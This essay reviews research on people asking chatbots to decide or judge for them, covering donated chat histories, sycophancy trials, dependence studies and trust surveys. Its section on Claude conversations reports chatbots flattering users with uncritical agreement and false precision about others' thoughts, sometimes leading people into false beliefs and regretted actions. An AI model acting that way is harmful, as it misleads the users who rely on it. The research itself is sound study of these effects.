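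The researchers had a language model label 68,000 prompts from two public collections, one of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and a smaller one from 2026. Most were not personal questions of these kinds. Among those that were, over 90% of requests about understanding or judging were "tell me" requests, compared with 44% to 56% of those about choosing or writing. In the older collection, requests to interpret a situation or pass judgement made up a growing share of the personal questions. As a share of all prompts, only the rise in requests for interpretation was statistically clear.

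The more revealing data came from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The "tell me" share of their personal questions rose over time, with a correlation of 0.80 with date. This correlation indicates a steady rise but doesn't measure its size.

The details don't fit the idea that people are giving up their own judgement in general. Over the last two years of the data, the odds that a message asked for a decision rose by about 35% a year for messages about work or learning, but didn't rise for messages about relationships. Requests to pass judgement increased in both areas, while requests to write something from scratch fell in both. If a growing intolerance of uncertainty were causing the trend, people should presumably have asked for decisions about their relationships more often too.

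The donors were also an unusual group. The researchers accepted only people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. Of the 139 who qualified, 52 finished the study. The chatbots also got much better over those years, so donors may have asked for more decisions because the advice was better.

The labels are less of a worry. The labelling model's agreement with two human experts was 0.65 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other about as well. Random labelling errors would tend to hide a trend, but a gradual change in how people phrase their questions could produce a false one.

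### What the donors thought of their own use

Before seeing the analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked asking AI to decide for them fourth, but it came first. They ranked getting information to make their own judgement second, but it came second to last.

The labels describe the donors' wording rather than the purpose they reported. A person who types "what should I do?" may only want some options, and asking that is the quickest way to get them. Still, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate, and about two-thirds expressed surprise. One "felt a little gross" about the result.

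The charts may have contributed to this discomfort. They labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few adults would like to see the first label on most of their questions. Twenty-five donors said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they wanted to, and four said less. Nineteen planned to rely on it less for answers. Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether they managed to, which would have been a good test of dependence.

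### Whether they wanted certainty

Donors mostly gave practical reasons for taking personal questions to AI. It was available when they needed it (81%), it was faster or easier than asking a person (65%), and it felt less judgemental (58%). A few comments fit Nowotny's argument better. One donor described "decision overwhelm" and wanting something else to take care of it. Another wanted to escape uncertainty when under stress and asked AI to make decisions, but so far has preferred to work things out alone once life returned to normal.

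Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people talked with an AI about a decision they were unsure about. Half knew it was an AI, while the researchers told the other half that it was another participant. People asked to be told what to think or do in 20.0% of their messages if they knew they were talking to an AI, and in 11.1% if they had been told it was another participant.

The first messages showed no clear difference (29.7% and 26.4%). The gap appeared only after the partner had replied. The AI had instructions to write like a human when posing as one, so the gap may be due as much to how the AI wrote as to what people expected from it.

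Participants asked the acknowledged AI for more decisions, but they rated both kinds of partner about equally trustworthy, and their leanings shifted by about the same amount after talking to either. Need for closure did not predict who asked for a decision, but people who described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask. These results are weak evidence that people ask because they crave certainty, and better evidence that they ask whoever seems friendly and helpful.

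### Weeks with a flattering chatbot

Researchers can also test the charge with sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, some with a neutral one and some with one that challenged them. The rest had no AI.

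At the end, people with the agreeable AI still slightly preferred taking a personal problem to friends and family over taking it to the AI. But this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral AI. Feeling understood accounted for more than half of this effect. Feeling more certain did not account for it, and people with the agreeable AI were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one.

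In a separate survey for the same paper, 228 people rated what they wanted from an adviser. They valued certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about next steps, somewhat more from people close to them than from AI. If certainty were AI's main attraction, they should have valued it more from AI.

Cheng and colleagues later labelled 95,405 messages from this trial. "Tell me" requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable AI, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. Flattery therefore had no special effect, since the challenging AI drew about as many of these requests as the agreeable one. Both took a side, unlike the neutral AI, but they drew only about one more request per hundred messages than it did. Requests to the agreeable AI rose over the three weeks, but with so few time points it is hard to tell whether they rose faster than requests to the neutral one.

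Companies have some reason to build chatbots that take a side. When Cheng and colleagues trained models to leave more of the judging to the user, 200 people preferred the original, more directive answers. But they chose the new models' answers when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation.

### What changes with repeated use

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version used earlier conversations, another used a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation hardly affected these trends, although many people expect it to be the main danger.

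Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the changes might partly reflect answering the same survey five days in a row. On the last day, the AI also suggested impossible uses for a household object, which participants could accept. Those with personalised versions accepted no more of them than the others. Because the researchers ran this test only once, it can't show whether people had become less careful during the week.

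People's enjoyment of a chatbot and their desire for it can diverge within four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to every weekday. Some versions were friendly and others were distant. The friendly versions became less engaging over the month, yet people grew sadder about conversations ending, especially in the final week. Participants' emotional and social health was no better with the friendly versions than with the distant ones.

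For 23% of participants, desire for the AI rose while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. The friendly versions added one such person for every 23 people who used them. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21% of people with the distant versions and 25% of people with the friendly ones showed this pattern. So friendliness can't explain most of these cases, and some may reflect only small drifts in people's ratings.

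Heavy use often goes with signs of dependence, but it is hard to tell which comes first. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month more dependent and lonelier. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer.

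Why people use AI may matter more than how many hours they spend on it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI. People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, later reported more problematic use, mainly if they had come to use AI to manage their feelings. The link with managing feelings is partly built into the measure, because the original version of the problematic-use scale counts using a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a symptom.

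### Conversations in which people hand over judgement

Averages can hide a small number of people in serious trouble. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

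Some users asked AI to write romantic messages word for word, sent them and came back for more. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

These rates are far below the rate in the donated histories, where almost 15% of messages about relationships asked for a verdict. But the two studies set very different thresholds. Cheng and colleagues count a single request for a verdict, while Sharma and colleagues call a case severe only when, for example, someone hands over many decisions across different parts of life. Neither study's figures estimate how many people are dependent.

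The Claude study offers some direct support for the charge of false certainty. When a chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was most often through flattering agreement, and next most often through false precision about things nobody could know, such as another person's thoughts. Users often invited this by asking for confirmation and building on each reply. If they wanted certainty, many seem to have wanted it only about what they already believed.

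Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected new models, more trusting users or a change in who gave ratings. Users approved of these conversations more often than of conversations in general, so training models on approval alone might make the problem worse.

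### Using AI without trusting it

Regular use of AI does not always mean blind trust in it. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, about 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Since the other 54% were not willing to trust it, at least one person in five must have used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. In countries that had taken part in an earlier survey, trust had fallen since 2022 while use had grown, the same pattern as among programmers.

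Use has probably increased since then. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2026 surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. (The gap between two such similar countries suggests that the surveys asked different questions.)

Distrust doesn't necessarily make people careful. In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Their reliance may have been blind, but for many of them it wasn't based on trust. Nowotny's remarks about personal messages suggest that people might also distrust AI in general yet believe their own chatbot, which a general question about trust would miss.

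Several other motives could produce the same daily use, and each would respond to a different remedy.

| Reason for use | Attitude to the answers | What should reduce use |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | They are right | Seeing serious mistakes |
| Convenience | They are good enough for the purpose | A quicker alternative, or higher stakes |
| Habit | The user hardly thinks about it | A change of routine |
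| Resignation | They may be wrong, but there is no way round them | A real chance to refuse |

Donors most often gave convenience as their reason, which makes sense when checking is more trouble than a likely mistake. Habit is harder to detect because people don't notice it. One donor resolved to think before asking and admitted, "Right now I just type what comes to my head".

Resignation means going along with something one dislikes because resistance seems pointless. In 2015, Joseph Turow and colleagues found it among Americans they surveyed about companies that collect personal data. Some 58% wanted control over what marketers learned about them but had come to accept that they had little. Companies might have taken these people's continued use of websites as consent, or even trust. One donor in the oracle study wanted to use AI less but found it "kind of unavoidable" at work. An employee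 whose manager expects AI-assisted output is in a similar position to a caseworker who must follow a fraud score.

### Reasonable delegation

Handing over a decision can be sensible. People let accountants choose how to file their taxes, and a parent who asks a chatbot to plan the week's meals may prefer to think about other things. Sharma and colleagues argue that deference is not harmful in itself and that losing a skill need not be either. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if they have GPS.

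Feeling dependent on AI is also not enough to show that someone is dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four said they felt dependent on AI, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants associated dependence with frequent use, saving effort and delegating tasks. A person could do all of these in moderation and give them up without much trouble. Three other signs would distinguish dependence from reasonable delegation more clearly.

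One form of dependence is losing a skill that the person still needs. Participants in the survey by Milton and colleagues described their abilities wasting away, though people are poor judges of this. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides stronger evidence, from Polish hospitals that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When experienced doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before it was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes could have contributed. If the loss is real, it matters more than forgetting how to navigate by the stars, because a doctor needs the skill to notice what the AI has missed. Nobody has shown a comparable decline in people's ability to make their own decisions about jobs or relationships.

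Another sign of dependence is being unable to stop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of the 439 who answered a second survey about a year later, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. This suggests that many people can stop, even on a service built for attachment, although another 743 of the original participants did not answer the second survey. A trial could ask regular users not to consult AI on personal questions for a month, then record how many gave in, how distressed they were, and whether they put off decisions or made them another way. People who had delegated decisions to AI for convenience should find the month irritating but manageable.

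The third sign is regret. Almost half of the donors in the oracle study used AI more than they wanted to, which is a mild form of regret. In 0.018% of the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Many of these people had sent a message the AI wrote and regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me". That figure is probably an underestimate, because few people would return to a chatbot to tell it they regretted following its advice.

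Regret also depends on discovering the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found more cases, 0.048%, in which users had adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret, because they still believed what the chatbot had told them.
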